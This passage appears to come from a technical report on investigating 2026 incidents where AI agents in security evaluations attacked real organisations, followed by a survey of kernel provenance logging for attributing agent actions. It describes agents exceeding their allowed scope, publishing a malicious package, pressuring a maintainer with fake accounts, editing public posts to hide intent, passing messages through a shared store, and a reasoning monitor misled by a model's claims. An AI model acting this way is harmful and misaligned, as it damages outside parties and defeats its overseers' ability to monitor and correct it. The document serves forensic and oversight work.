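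The companies had been in contact on 17 July, before OpenAI knew of its role. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face discovered the hostname. If Hugging Face had it by 17 July, exchanging identifiers could have connected the two cases before OpenAI's own alert. Organisations could make such an exchange a standard part of the first call after a breach. They would need to share only hostnames, outside accounts, fingerprints of stolen credentials, and times in UTC.

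A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the credential. Two companies can compare hashes of long random credentials without disclosing the credentials. This works less well for hostnames, because someone can guess likely names and hash each one to find a match. Both sides also need to keep evidence that a normal clean-up would destroy. The match in July was possible because Hugging Face could still tell which credentials it had replaced, and because OpenAI copied the files in the outside account before removing them.

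### Anthropic's search of past runs

No victim had come forward when Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so at first it had nobody to compare findings with. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

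The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The third, an internal research model, broke into systems near its assigned target and eventually stopped.

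In its first search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff discovered that the agent had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

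Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how many incidents the search misses. Even if the known incidents were a random sample of all incidents, which they are not, the result would be statistically compatible with a search that finds only about 40% of them. Anthropic also has no second record to check against, whereas METR had the message board.

However, starting from network addresses was probably a sound choice. Anthropic separately tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A public address in a transcript is evidence that does not depend on the model's interpretation, although the second pass still relied on Claude's judgement.

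The transcripts established what the models did and what reasons they gave. Anthropic also found no sign of coordination between agents, goals beyond the assigned task or attempts to conceal evidence. What the models believed was harder to establish. In July the company stated that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew that claim and wrote that it should not have relied solely on what Claude "said it believed". It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue.

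One reason for the change was a comparison in which Anthropic took the tool outputs Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1% of its actions. So it was able to recognise the evidence, but something in its situation kept it from doing so. This does not establish that it secretly knew the truth. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations and found weak hints of unstated doubt, but it regards them as inconclusive because the tools used to examine activations can produce false explanations.

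### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found a malicious code change that the agent had submitted to a real open-source project. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

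The testers then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise with automated scans and expert reading. In ten of them, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions since 25 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5, across nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious sequence, fake accounts pressed the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

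Some of the evidence was on GitHub, the public platform that hosts the project. When someone there questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The edits could have misled an investigator who saw only the public page, but the transcript of the run would contain them. Agents in supposedly separate runs also influenced each other through GitHub. One left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI and GitHub have since removed these traces, so anyone checking the links between runs now depends on the transcripts and any copies the two organisations kept.

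AISI could not determine from this material when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent had referred to them as "personas". In October the institute published the results of an attempt to answer the question by experiment.

### What replay adds, and what it changes

A log records only one sequence of events, so it cannot show whether the model would have done the same thing again under the same conditions, or what it would have done if a particular piece of information had been different. Investigators can test both by restarting the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript, with or without edits. Anthropic calls this resampling.

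Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. Long agent runs periodically replace their history with a summary, a step called compaction, and the team had the model write one there. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the replies to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet. In a separate branch, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and would harm anyone.

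After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 additions. When the team also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. A false belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore cannot fully explain the attacks, at least for the replayed model. The size of the gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. Six of the seven models tested showed a gap when asked about harm, and three showed a clear gap when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

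Anthropic's resampling of its own incidents overturned an earlier reading of a log. In July, the company had been somewhat reassured that its most recent model, an internal research model, recognised a real company and stopped. When researchers restarted that model from the same point and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of attempts, so the log had recorded an unusual outcome. The experiment did not measure how often the model would stop if allowed more actions, which affects how unusual that outcome was. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but if the same reasoning carried over from one stretch to the next, it might have continued indefinitely.

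The two organisations' results for Mythos 5 seem to conflict. Anthropic found that an unambiguous line identifying a host as part of the public internet always stopped the model from uploading its package by the original route, although in 22% of attempts the model looked for a simulated alternative. None of AISI's 16 additions stopped the model. The incidents and tasks differed, but the position of the warning may also matter. Anthropic's line appeared in the output just before the model's next step. In another Anthropic test, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last, and 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own work followed it. AISI put its information in a summary at the start of up to 50 turns.

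These replays all differ from the original run. AISI's began from a summary, which leaves things out, and compaction itself seems to affect the answers. In Anthropic's transcript, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged real-world impact rose from almost zero to about 40% after a compaction. The invented tool replies may be less convincing than real ones. Most resampling also keeps the earlier part of the transcript, so the model starts with a record of its own misconduct and may continue it. Even a rerun that reproduced every word would only confirm the log and wouldn't show how else the model might have acted.

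The most serious difference is that a model in a replay is in a simulation. Mythos 5 was wrong when it called its targets simulated in the original incident, but a model that says the same in a replay is right, and if it then attacks, it may be showing good judgement about its surroundings. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They also think that Opus 5.5, which never attacked, may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models do better in these replays because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. Replays that the model can recognise will not resolve this disagreement.

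Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has noted that nothing is real, because some models make the same remark in real use. That seems right for misconduct. Good behaviour in a replay should be treated more cautiously, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well that it may lack elsewhere. When an investigator starts by asking why a run went as it did, replay is most useful for ruling out explanations. It can show that the attack did not require a false belief, but not what the model believed during the original run.

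### The cases side by side

| Investigator | Records held | Dwell time | Who found the event | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with METR | Transcripts, the message board, security alerts | 69 days from the first message to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI's security monitoring, then a comparison with Hugging Face | What agents did to the records after 13 July, as far as outsiders can tell |
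| Hugging Face | Its own logs, logs from the outside sandbox | At most about two days after entry into production | Its own AI-assisted monitoring | The model, the operator and the motive, until OpenAI came forward |
| Anthropic | Transcripts with reasoning, and the models themselves | About three months for the April runs, at least six for the January run | Anthropic, searching after OpenAI's disclosure | What the models believed, and what the search missed |
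| UK AISI | Transcripts, network alerts, traces on GitHub | At most three days | Its security team, through a Tor alert | When the model understood that its targets were real |

The dwell times suggest that network monitoring finds this kind of activity faster than reading transcripts afterwards does. Four cases are too few to establish that, and the way they came to light makes the comparison less reliable. A dwell time can be measured only after someone discovers the intrusion, so the longest ones may still be missing from the table. The table also omits cases whose records did not survive and cases that companies found but did not disclose.

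The clustering of the discoveries in July and August also reflects when people searched more than how the agents behaved. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had published, and found one run that had gone unnoticed since January. AISI has reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts since its own incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent in that incident set off AISI's original alert by using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An agent that used an ordinary connection would not have triggered that alert.

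## Recording cause and effect on a single machine

The investigators in these cases worked mainly from transcripts, network alerts and the logs of individual services. But one command can start dozens of processes and change files that don't appear in its output. The operating system can record what a command did independently of the printed text, which agents sometimes falsified in July.

### From system calls to a graph

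A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Each such request is a system call. A logger that records these calls can turn them into a provenance graph almost mechanically. When a process reads a file, data flows from the file to the process, so the graph gets an edge in that direction. A write adds an edge from the process to the file. Starting a new process adds an edge from parent to child, and receiving network data adds one from the connection to the process.

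*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) presented BackTracker, which Li and colleagues describe as the earliest method of investigating attacks with such a graph. BackTracker identifies a file by its number on the disk, so it can still follow the file after a rename. Memory is harder to track because a process can map a file into its memory and then read or change it without making further system calls. BackTracker cannot observe those accesses, so it assumes they may happen at any time from the mapping until the process exits. This produces some false connections but avoids missing real ones.

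### Tracing backward from a symptom

A backward trace starts from an object, usually a file or a process, that an investigator already knows to be wrong. Every object in the trace has a time threshold, and an event can matter to that object only if it happened before the threshold. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the suspicious object in the graph. Its threshold is the earliest time at which the investigator knows it was wrong.
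2. Read the log from the newest event to the oldest.
3. For each event, check whether it affected an object already in the graph before that object's threshold. If it did not, skip it.
4. If it did, add the event as an edge. If its source is new to the graph, add the source too, with the time of the event as its threshold.
5. Stop at the beginning of the log.

Suppose three processes called fetch, test and clean share two files, config.txt and result.txt. At time 6, an investigator notices that result.txt contains a false test result. The trace reads the log from the bottom of this table to the top.

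| Time | Event | Direction of flow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch writes config.txt | fetch → config.txt | Kept: config.txt is in the graph with threshold 2, so fetch joins with threshold 1 |
| 2 | test reads config.txt | config.txt → test | Kept: test is in the graph with threshold 4, so config.txt joins with threshold 2 |
| 3 | clean writes config.txt | clean → config.txt | Dropped: config.txt is not in the graph yet |
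| 4 | test writes result.txt | test → result.txt | Kept: result.txt has threshold 6, so test joins with threshold 4 |
| 5 | clean reads result.txt | result.txt → clean | Dropped: clean is not in the graph |

The trace keeps the events at times 1, 2 and 4, which lead from result.txt back to fetch. It drops the event at time 5 because reading a file does not change its contents. It also drops the event at time 3, when clean changed config.txt, because test had already read the file at time 2. A graph without times would make clean look like a possible cause, since it would link clean to config.txt, config.txt to test, and test to result.txt. Reading the log backward excludes clean automatically, because the trace adds config.txt to the graph only when it reaches time 2, after it has already passed time 3.

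Some events, such as file mappings, last for a while. If an event runs from time *x* to time *y* and affects an object with threshold *t*, the trace includes the event when *x* < *t* and gives a newly added source the threshold min(*t*, *y*). If fetch had kept config.txt mapped from time 1 to time 5, fetch's threshold would be min(2, 5) = 2, because nothing it did to the file after time 2 could have reached test.

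King and Chen tried the method on a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable machine set up to attract intruders. After one break-in, they found a modified login program. The log for that day contained about 1.2 million events. Tracing causes backward removed more than 99% of them, but the remaining 9,825 were still far too many to read. The graph became readable only after people chose further filters, which dropped files that nobody had changed during the period, small helper processes, and four files that almost every login or command shell touches. This left 28 events, which led back to the web server through which the intruder had entered.

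### Messages in file names

One of those decisions, leaving low-control events out of the 2003 results, is riskier with AI agents than it was then. King and Chen define low-control events as those that affect other processes only incidentally, such as creating a file name in a folder. An intruder can easily use high-control events, such as changing a program file, to accomplish something. If BackTracker tracked low-control events, a process that listed a shared temporary folder would depend on every process that had ever created a file there.

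King and Chen argue that this loses little. Existing programs don't generally carry out arbitrary tasks just because a new file name has appeared. An intruder could write a program that does, but writing and running it would create high-control events that the trace would pick up.

An AI agent, however, is an existing program that may carry out an arbitrary task because a new file name has appeared. When it lists a folder, the names go to a language model, which may follow instructions in them. OpenAI's agents communicated this way on the package store. On a single machine, a trace that omits directory listings would miss this channel. Including all of them would clutter the trace again, so a sensible compromise is probably to log them but leave them out of the trace until an investigator asks for them.

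### Where to capture the events

A capture point is where a logger observes an event and records it. The traditional choice on Linux is the audit daemon, auditd, which records system calls. *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) explains why auditd is slow. The kernel runs every call, even those nobody wants to record, through several filters while the calling program waits, and then sends the results to a separate program over a slow channel.

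Linux also has security hooks, points where the kernel consults security modules before a process uses a file, a connection or another protected object. The research systems Hi-Fi, Linux Provenance Modules and CamFlow record events at these hooks. Han and colleagues favour this approach because the hooks are meant to lie on every path information can take, so an intrusion should be hard to hide. But a single file read can trigger many hooks, which gives the logger more to process.

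Newer collectors use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel after the kernel has checked that they cannot crash it. These collectors usually don't require changes to the kernel itself. Commercial products have also moved to eBPF. Microsoft, citing performance and stability, has replaced auditd with eBPF as a supplementary source of events for its Linux security software.

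In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich compared several collectors with their own eBPF collector. Two of their workloads were a simulated mail server, which creates and deletes many files, and a script that repeatedly starts a tiny program. The researchers knew in advance how many system calls each workload would make, so they could count the missing records. In the table below, the Hi-Fi figure comes from Ma and colleagues and the rest from Sekar and colleagues.

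| Collector | Capture point | Measured cost | Events lost under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | System calls | Workloads ran about 5 to 8 times slower | None in single-core tests |
| Hi-Fi | Security hooks | 3% slowdown on one representative workload | No figure |
| Linux Provenance Modules | Security hooks | No comparable figure | No figure |
| CamFlow | Security hooks | Logger used 3.6 to 5.8 times as much processor time as the workload, with losses held below 10% | About 66% on the mail server at full speed |
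| eAudit | System calls, through eBPF | Logger used 4–5% as much processor time as the workload | None on up to 12 cores |

Sekar and colleagues left out Hi-Fi and Linux Provenance Modules because both run on kernels more than ten years old. Their omission matters for the 3% figure, because a low overhead can be misleading if nobody has counted the lost events. When they ran the mail server at full speed, CamFlow slowed it by roughly the published amount, but only because CamFlow was discarding most of the events. It captured every event only when the workloads ran 8 to 16 times slower.

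Losses on this scale can ruin a backward trace, which needs every event in a chain. If a collector lost 66% of events at random, the three-event chain from result.txt to fetch would survive only about 4% of the time (0.34³). Real losses probably cluster in busy periods rather than occurring at random, and an agent can create a busy period without intending to.

eBPF alone does not explain eAudit's advantage. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, which describes a way of attaching eBPF programs to the security hooks, reports better performance than comparable audit systems. Yet ProvBPF, a collector built on that method, lost about 98% of the mail-server events in the tests by Sekar and colleagues. Two other eBPF tools, Tracee and Tetragon, lost about 90%.

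The main difference is in how eAudit moves records out of the kernel. On the 12-core test machine, placing a message in the queue takes about 0.8 microseconds and waking the logging program takes another 2.9. A simple design pays both costs for every system call. eAudit puts 100 records in each message and wakes the logger once every eight messages, so the average cost per call is

0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds,

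compared with 3.7 for the simple design. Without this buffering, eAudit itself lost more than half of the events in many multi-core tests. The price is that recent records wait briefly in memory, where an intruder might still erase them.

The comparison probably favors eAudit somewhat. Its designers ran the tests, and they measured its processor time on a newer machine than the one used for CamFlow's figure in the table. They also had to run CamFlow and ProvBPF inside a virtual machine, while auditd ran directly on the hardware. The 4–5% counts only the logger's processor time. The workloads themselves took 18% longer on average with eAudit running, or 5.8% longer excluding three tests designed to make as many system calls as possible. Still, the gap in lost events is probably too large for these differences to explain.

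How much auditd slows a machine also depends heavily on the workload. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most about 43%, compared with a five- to eightfold slowdown in the eAudit tests. The web and file servers in Ma and colleagues' tests probably did more work between system calls. A lab could not predict the slowdown on its own machines from either figure.

Each capture point has blind spots. Collectors that record system calls, such as auditd and eAudit, miss kernel activity that no system call triggers, although Sekar and colleagues doubt that this matters much for investigations. These collectors also record the arguments of a read or write but not the data, so an investigator can learn that a process wrote 4,000 bytes to a file but not what those bytes were. The hooks used by Hi-Fi, Linux Provenance Modules and CamFlow fire only when a process uses an object that the kernel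 protects, which is a problem for one of the remedies below.

None of these collectors can follow what happens inside a process between calls. *Lprov* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that tools based on system calls failed to identify attacks that worked through malicious or vulnerable software libraries. In the paper's tests, recording library calls as well solved this problem and increased running time by 7.0%. More generally, it is hard to verify that a collector records everything it should. *ProvMark* (Chan, Cheney and colleagues) notes that developers had been checking this by hand, and that they do not always agree on what a correct record looks like.

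### Dependency explosion

Even a collector that loses nothing runs into trouble with processes that run for a long time. Suppose a process handles 1,000 requests one after another, and for each request reads one file and then writes another. The kernel log does not reveal which input shaped which output. A trace that must not miss a real cause has to assume that each output may depend on every earlier input. The first output then has one possible source, the second has two, and the last has 1,000. That makes

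1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500

possible links, of which only 1,000 are real. The time rule of the backward trace has already helped here. Li and colleagues put the worst case at *m* × *n* links for *m* inputs and *n* outputs, which would be a million.

The false links then spread. If another long-running process reads one of the outputs, it inherits all of that output's possible sources and passes them on to everything it writes. Soon nearly everything on the machine appears connected to everything else. This is called dependency explosion. A faster collector cannot fix it, because the missing information is inside the process.

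### Splitting execution into units

BEEP, an earlier system by some of the researchers behind ProTracer, divides a program's run into units and connects an output only to earlier inputs in the same unit. Its designers examined more than 100 open-source applications and found that a program usually spends most of its running time in a loop. Each pass through the loop handles a fairly independent task, such as one client's request, so BEEP treats each pass as a unit. It modifies the program to mark each unit's start and end with a special system call. In the example above, this would leave just the 1,000 real links.

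Sometimes a task moves from one unit to another. For example, one part of a browser may put a download request in a queue, and another part may take it out. BEEP also marks these memory operations, so that the trace can link the two units.

MPI, a later system, also splits execution into units. According to Sekar and colleagues, both BEEP and MPI collect their events through auditd, which slows them down. Moving the technique to the security hooks would be difficult, because BEEP's special calls use no protected object and so trigger no hook. Ma and colleagues raise this problem for Hi-Fi.

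The method works only if the designers can find the units. BEEP and ProTracer rely on trial runs to identify the loops and the memory operations that connect them. If the runs miss a loop, or the program has none, the whole execution becomes one unit and the explosion returns. If they miss a connection between units, the trace loses a real cause. An investigator can notice an explosion, but nothing in the finished graph shows that a link is missing.

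### Tracking data and replaying execution

ProTracer keeps BEEP's units but records less about them. When a unit reads a file or receives network data, ProTracer labels the unit with that source and usually writes nothing to the log. When the unit writes a file or sends data, ProTracer logs one entry with all the labels the unit has collected. For example, a unit that receives data from connections *x*₁ and *x*₂ and then writes file *f* produces the single entry *f* ← {*x*₁, *x*₂}. If another unit reads *f*, it receives a label that leads back to that entry.

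Ma and colleagues staged five attacks, including a phishing email and the theft of a document, and traced their effects with both ProTracer and BEEP. ProTracer identified the same sources and processes as BEEP, but its graphs were smaller, with 82 to 305 nodes compared with 148 to 864. ProTracer slowed servers by less than 7%. These results are encouraging, but each experiment lasted less than five hours, and most of the programs on the test machines already contained BEEP's markers.

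Tracking data through every instruction of a program is more precise and does not depend on finding units. Li and colleagues report that it slows programs by a factor of two to ten or more, which makes it too slow to run all the time. They also describe a faster approach that runs two copies of a program and compares their outputs to infer whether a particular input made a difference.

Record and replay postpones instruction-level tracking, which is slow, until an investigation. During normal operation, the system saves whatever could vary between runs, such as incoming network data, so that investigators can later repeat the execution exactly and track the repeat. The research system RAIN uses the system-call graph to choose which processes to replay, so only those need the slow analysis. Sekar and colleagues left RAIN out of their comparison because it puts precision ahead of speed, so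 they give no comparable figure for it.

King and Chen recorded a whole virtual machine, which let them replay real attacks with and without BackTracker's logger and compare the running times. The logger added 9% to the running time on a very busy machine and nothing measurable on a nearly idle one. The replay ran busy periods within a few percent of their original speed and skipped idle ones.

An exact replay of a sandbox takes the agent's commands from the recording, so unlike the resampling that Anthropic and UK AISI used, it does not run the model again. Investigators could therefore reproduce the commands' effects even if the developer had locked the model away, as OpenAI did after the July incident. They would learn nothing new from the replay about why the model chose those commands.

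### One tool runner, many agent actions

A sandbox host can produce dependency explosion very easily. A tool runner, for example, is a process that stays active for days and runs commands for many rollouts. It might read a note the agent downloaded for rollout 4127 and, a minute later, change a test file for rollout 9310. The kernel attributes both actions to the same process, so a backward trace from the test file leads to the note and to everything else the runner had read since it started.

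A marker like BEEP's would separate the two. At the start and end of each action, the tool runner would make a special call containing the rollout's ID and the tool call's number in the transcript. If the runner works on several actions at once, it also has to mark every switch between them. Any process that an action starts should inherit and keep the action's marker, because a background program launched in action 18 may still be writing files during action 40. The runner has to set the marker, not code that the agent can change, because an agent that could set its own marker could assign its actions to another rollout.

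Starting a fresh process for each action would be simpler, because the kernel already distinguishes between processes. The logger would need only one entry per process, linking it to its tool call. But some agents need a session that stays open, for instance to keep a large dataset in memory between commands.

In either design, the tool-call number links the kernel's record to the transcript. It would also give the exact time of each action, which METR had to estimate.

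BEEP assumes that units are fairly independent. That is reasonable between rollouts, which are supposed to be unrelated, but usually false within a rollout. A variable that the agent sets in one action may determine what happens in a later one, and the output of every command goes back into the conversation, where it can influence all later commands. A trace that stopped at the boundary of each action would therefore miss real causes.

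The marker therefore needs both the rollout identity and the tool-call number. The rollout identity lets a trace discard links between unrelated agents, unless a shared file or service connects them. The tool-call number identifies which command had a particular effect. Links between actions in the same rollout should stay in the graph as possible causes until someone checks them against the transcript.

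Programs that the agent writes are harder to handle because nobody has had a chance to insert markers. This matters little for a short script, since the whole run can reasonably be treated as one unit. Ma and colleagues make a similar argument about malware, where every action is of interest anyway. But if an agent sets up a small server that other agents use for a week, it will again be unclear which inputs led to which outputs.

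The published tests support this design only indirectly. BEEP and ProTracer worked on web servers, browsers and editors, which are not very different from a tool runner, but it is less clear that logging can keep up with a full sandbox host. DeepSeek's figures imply roughly 2,400 live sandboxes per machine. In its most demanding test, eAudit kept up with about 17 million system calls a second on 12 cores, which would allow each of 2,400 sandboxes about 7,000 calls a second. This is probably enough for agents that spend much of their time waiting for a model to respond, but perhaps not when thousands of them compile software at once. A sandbox host would normally have many more than 12 cores, and Sekar and colleagues expect that larger processors may require design changes, such as several parallel logging processes.

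Sandboxes that run as containers share the host's kernel, so one collector can cover all of them. Small virtual machines each have their own kernel, and a collector on the host does not record the system calls inside. A lab would have to put a logger in every virtual machine or observe each one from outside, as BackTracker did. Observing from outside protects the log, but King and Chen point out that an intruder who takes over the inner kernel can still act without BackTracker detecting it.

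Neither ProTracer nor eAudit was tested on accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the work of training and running models. A program typically maps an accelerator's memory once, then sends the accelerator work with few further system calls. The kernel might therefore record a training job opening the device and saving a checkpoint, but almost nothing in between.

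## Following activity across machines and shared services

A kernel log covers one machine. When a process sends data to another host, each machine's graph includes only its own end of the network connection. To follow the data, an investigator has to show that the two ends belong to the same connection. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) describes merging the graphs of individual hosts into one causal graph for a whole company. The accuracy of the merged graph depends on the identifiers used to connect the host graphs.

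### Joining the records of two hosts

A TCP connection, the usual kind for web traffic and file transfers, has an address and a port number at each end. The kernels on both machines can record these four values, which makes them a natural key for joining the machines' logs. The key must also include a time, because a later connection may reuse the same values.

*Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents RTAG, which matches each byte one machine sends with the same byte received by another. TCP delivers bytes in order, so the 7,500th byte sent is also the 7,500th received. Matching system calls would not work, because a sender may write 10,000 bytes in five equal calls while the receiver reads them in ten, which puts byte 7,500 in the fourth write but the eighth read. UDP can lose messages, so RTAG's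 kernel code adds a four-byte number to each message and removes it on arrival.

RTAG extends RAIN, the system that replays only selected processes. It uses the joined system-call graphs to identify processes that could have been involved in an attack, then replays those and tracks data through their instructions. In earlier systems, a replay on one host had to wait for labels from a replay on another. RTAG gives each replay temporary labels and translates them afterwards, so the replays can run in parallel.

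In one attack staged to test RTAG, stolen files left a programmer's machine along with ordinary uploads to a Git server. The full graph had about 8,300 nodes and 109,000 edges, but a forward trace from the password file needed only 39 nodes and 557 edges. Ji and colleagues ran 15 queries across six staged attacks, and all of them recovered the true data flows. Running the replays in parallel took 64% to 92% less time than running them one after another. However, the largest test had 12 machines, and RTAG depends on each machine's kernel being trustworthy. A host without RTAG appears in the graph only as an address and a port.

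Byte matching also gives the order of some events without any clocks, since nobody can receive a byte before someone sends it. For events that no message connects, the hosts' clocks have to agree. If both hosts logged a request and its reply, an investigator can estimate the difference between their clocks afterwards. Suppose host A sends a request at *t*₀ and gets the reply at *t*₃ by its own clock, while host B receives the request at *t*₁ and replies at *t*₂ by its clock. B's clock is then ahead by about

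((*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₃)) / 2.

With *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁ = 2.010, *t*₂ = 2.020 and *t*₃ = 0.030 seconds, the estimate is 2.000 seconds. The two messages spent a total of 0.020 seconds in transit, so the estimate is off by at most half that, 0.010 seconds.

### Containers and short-lived programs

Containers make these identifiers less reliable because Linux uses namespaces to give each container its own view of process numbers, file paths and network ports. *CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) examines how this affects a provenance graph. In one example, a shell inside a container starts a process numbered 10 in the container and 3030 on the host. An ordinary audit log contains both numbers, so the process appears in the graph as two unconnected nodes. The graph also wrongly merges two separate files into one, because the container and the host each have a file called /etc/passwd.

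The second error could be especially damaging on a host with thousands of sandboxes, because agents in different sandboxes often use the same file names. A graph that merged those files would connect rollouts that had never exchanged anything. Network connections can also fail to match. For example, if a program listens on port 4000 inside its container but other machines reach it through port 8000 on the host, a join on addresses and ports would find no match.

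CLARION translates the container's process numbers, paths, addresses and ports into the host's and keeps both versions. Chen and colleagues report added overhead of under 5%. They found the same naming problems in Sysdig, another Linux monitoring tool, so changing the collector might not solve them.

Serverless platforms run small programs, called functions, in containers that may disappear soon afterwards. Following a task through several functions requires an identifier that is passed from one to the next. In distributed tracing, the first service to receive a request gives it an identifier, and each later service copies that identifier into the requests it sends. *Alastor* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to investigations. The platform's gateway logs an identifier for every request to a function, and ALASTOR combines these with a table of which container had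 which address to connect the graphs from individual containers. It also keeps the graphs of containers that no longer exist.

Keeping them matters because platforms reuse containers to save time. An intruder can leave a file in a container's temporary folder during one call and pick it up in the next. DeepSeek's standing containers would allow the same thing if a clean-up missed a file.

ALASTOR slowed responses by 13.74% on average in a test shop application, but it doubled the response time of a text-analysis function that made many system calls. All the containers in these tests ran on one server, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform across a large cluster. A bigger problem for agent sandboxes is that part of ALASTOR runs inside each container and stores the local graph there until a central service collects it. An agent with the highest privileges in its container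 might stop that part or alter the graph. The gateway's log would be safer because it is outside the container.

### A message left in the package store

A request identifier cannot connect the agents that used OpenAI's package store as a message board, because writing a message and reading it were separate requests, perhaps days apart, with different identifiers. A join on network connections would link each agent to the store, but not the agents to each other.

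When one process writes data to a stored object and another reads that data, the second causally depends on the first, even if the two never run at the same time or exchange network traffic. On 19 July, for example, agents regained administrator access with signing-key material that earlier runs had left in the store's cache. Agents also controlled compromised machines at Hugging Face by leaving commands in a public dataset and collecting the results from it. A separate run later read four of the result files without connecting to those machines.

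If the graph represents the whole store as a single process, dependency explosion returns, so the store has to log each object separately. To link a write and a later read to particular runs, its access log would need these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | Puts all events on the store in order, even if other clocks are wrong |
| Operation and result | Separates writes from reads, and successful requests from failed ones |
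| Full path, plus all names returned by a folder listing | Identifies the message and who could have seen it |
| Hash of the content and, for cached items, its outside source | Detects a change of content under the same name |
| Identifier of a token unique to one sandbox | Leads to the run |
| Original source address and port | Provides a second route to the run |
| Request identifier set by the gateway | Leads to the exact tool call |

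The names returned by a folder listing are easy to overlook. When messages are written as folder names, an agent can read dozens of them by listing the parent folder, without opening anything. If the log contains only the parent folder's path, it won't show which messages the agent received.

Take rollouts 4127 and 9310 again, with the request for data now written as a folder name. The join uses three records:

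| Record | Write | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Store's access log | Entry 88,101, Tuesday 14:02:07: create folder "need-data-file", succeeded, token T51 | Entry 90,577, Wednesday 09:30:44: list parent folder, 40 names returned, including "need-data-file", token T87 |
| Token register | T51 belonged to sandbox A, Tuesday 13:58–14:16 | T87 belonged to sandbox B, Wednesday 09:21–09:39 |
| Scheduler's history | Sandbox A ran rollout 4127 | Sandbox B ran rollout 9310 |

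The investigator first matches the two log entries. A write *w* may have influenced a read *r* if the path in *w* is among the names returned to *r*, *w* has the lower entry number, and nobody deleted and recreated the folder in between. The investigator then uses the tokens to identify the sandboxes, and the scheduler's history to identify the rollouts. This gives a possible link from 4127 to 9310, although the first sandbox had been gone for 19 hours when the second started.

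The July board had roughly 63,000 messages and 1,200 agents, which gives up to about 75 million pairs of a message and an agent that might have seen it. The join can rule out pairs in which the agent never received the message, but investigators have to use the transcripts to settle the rest.

The shared credential broke this chain at the token. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution" of models' network actions among the risks that its original controls were meant to address, yet many workloads appeared in the store's records under one identity. On 5 and 6 July the company removed the credential from new workloads. That reduced what agents could do, but it may not have helped attribution, because on 19 July agents could still read parts of the cache anonymously, and an anonymous log entry is no easier to trace than one from a shared account. Each sandbox needs its own credential, and somebody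 has to keep the register that matches credentials to sandboxes.

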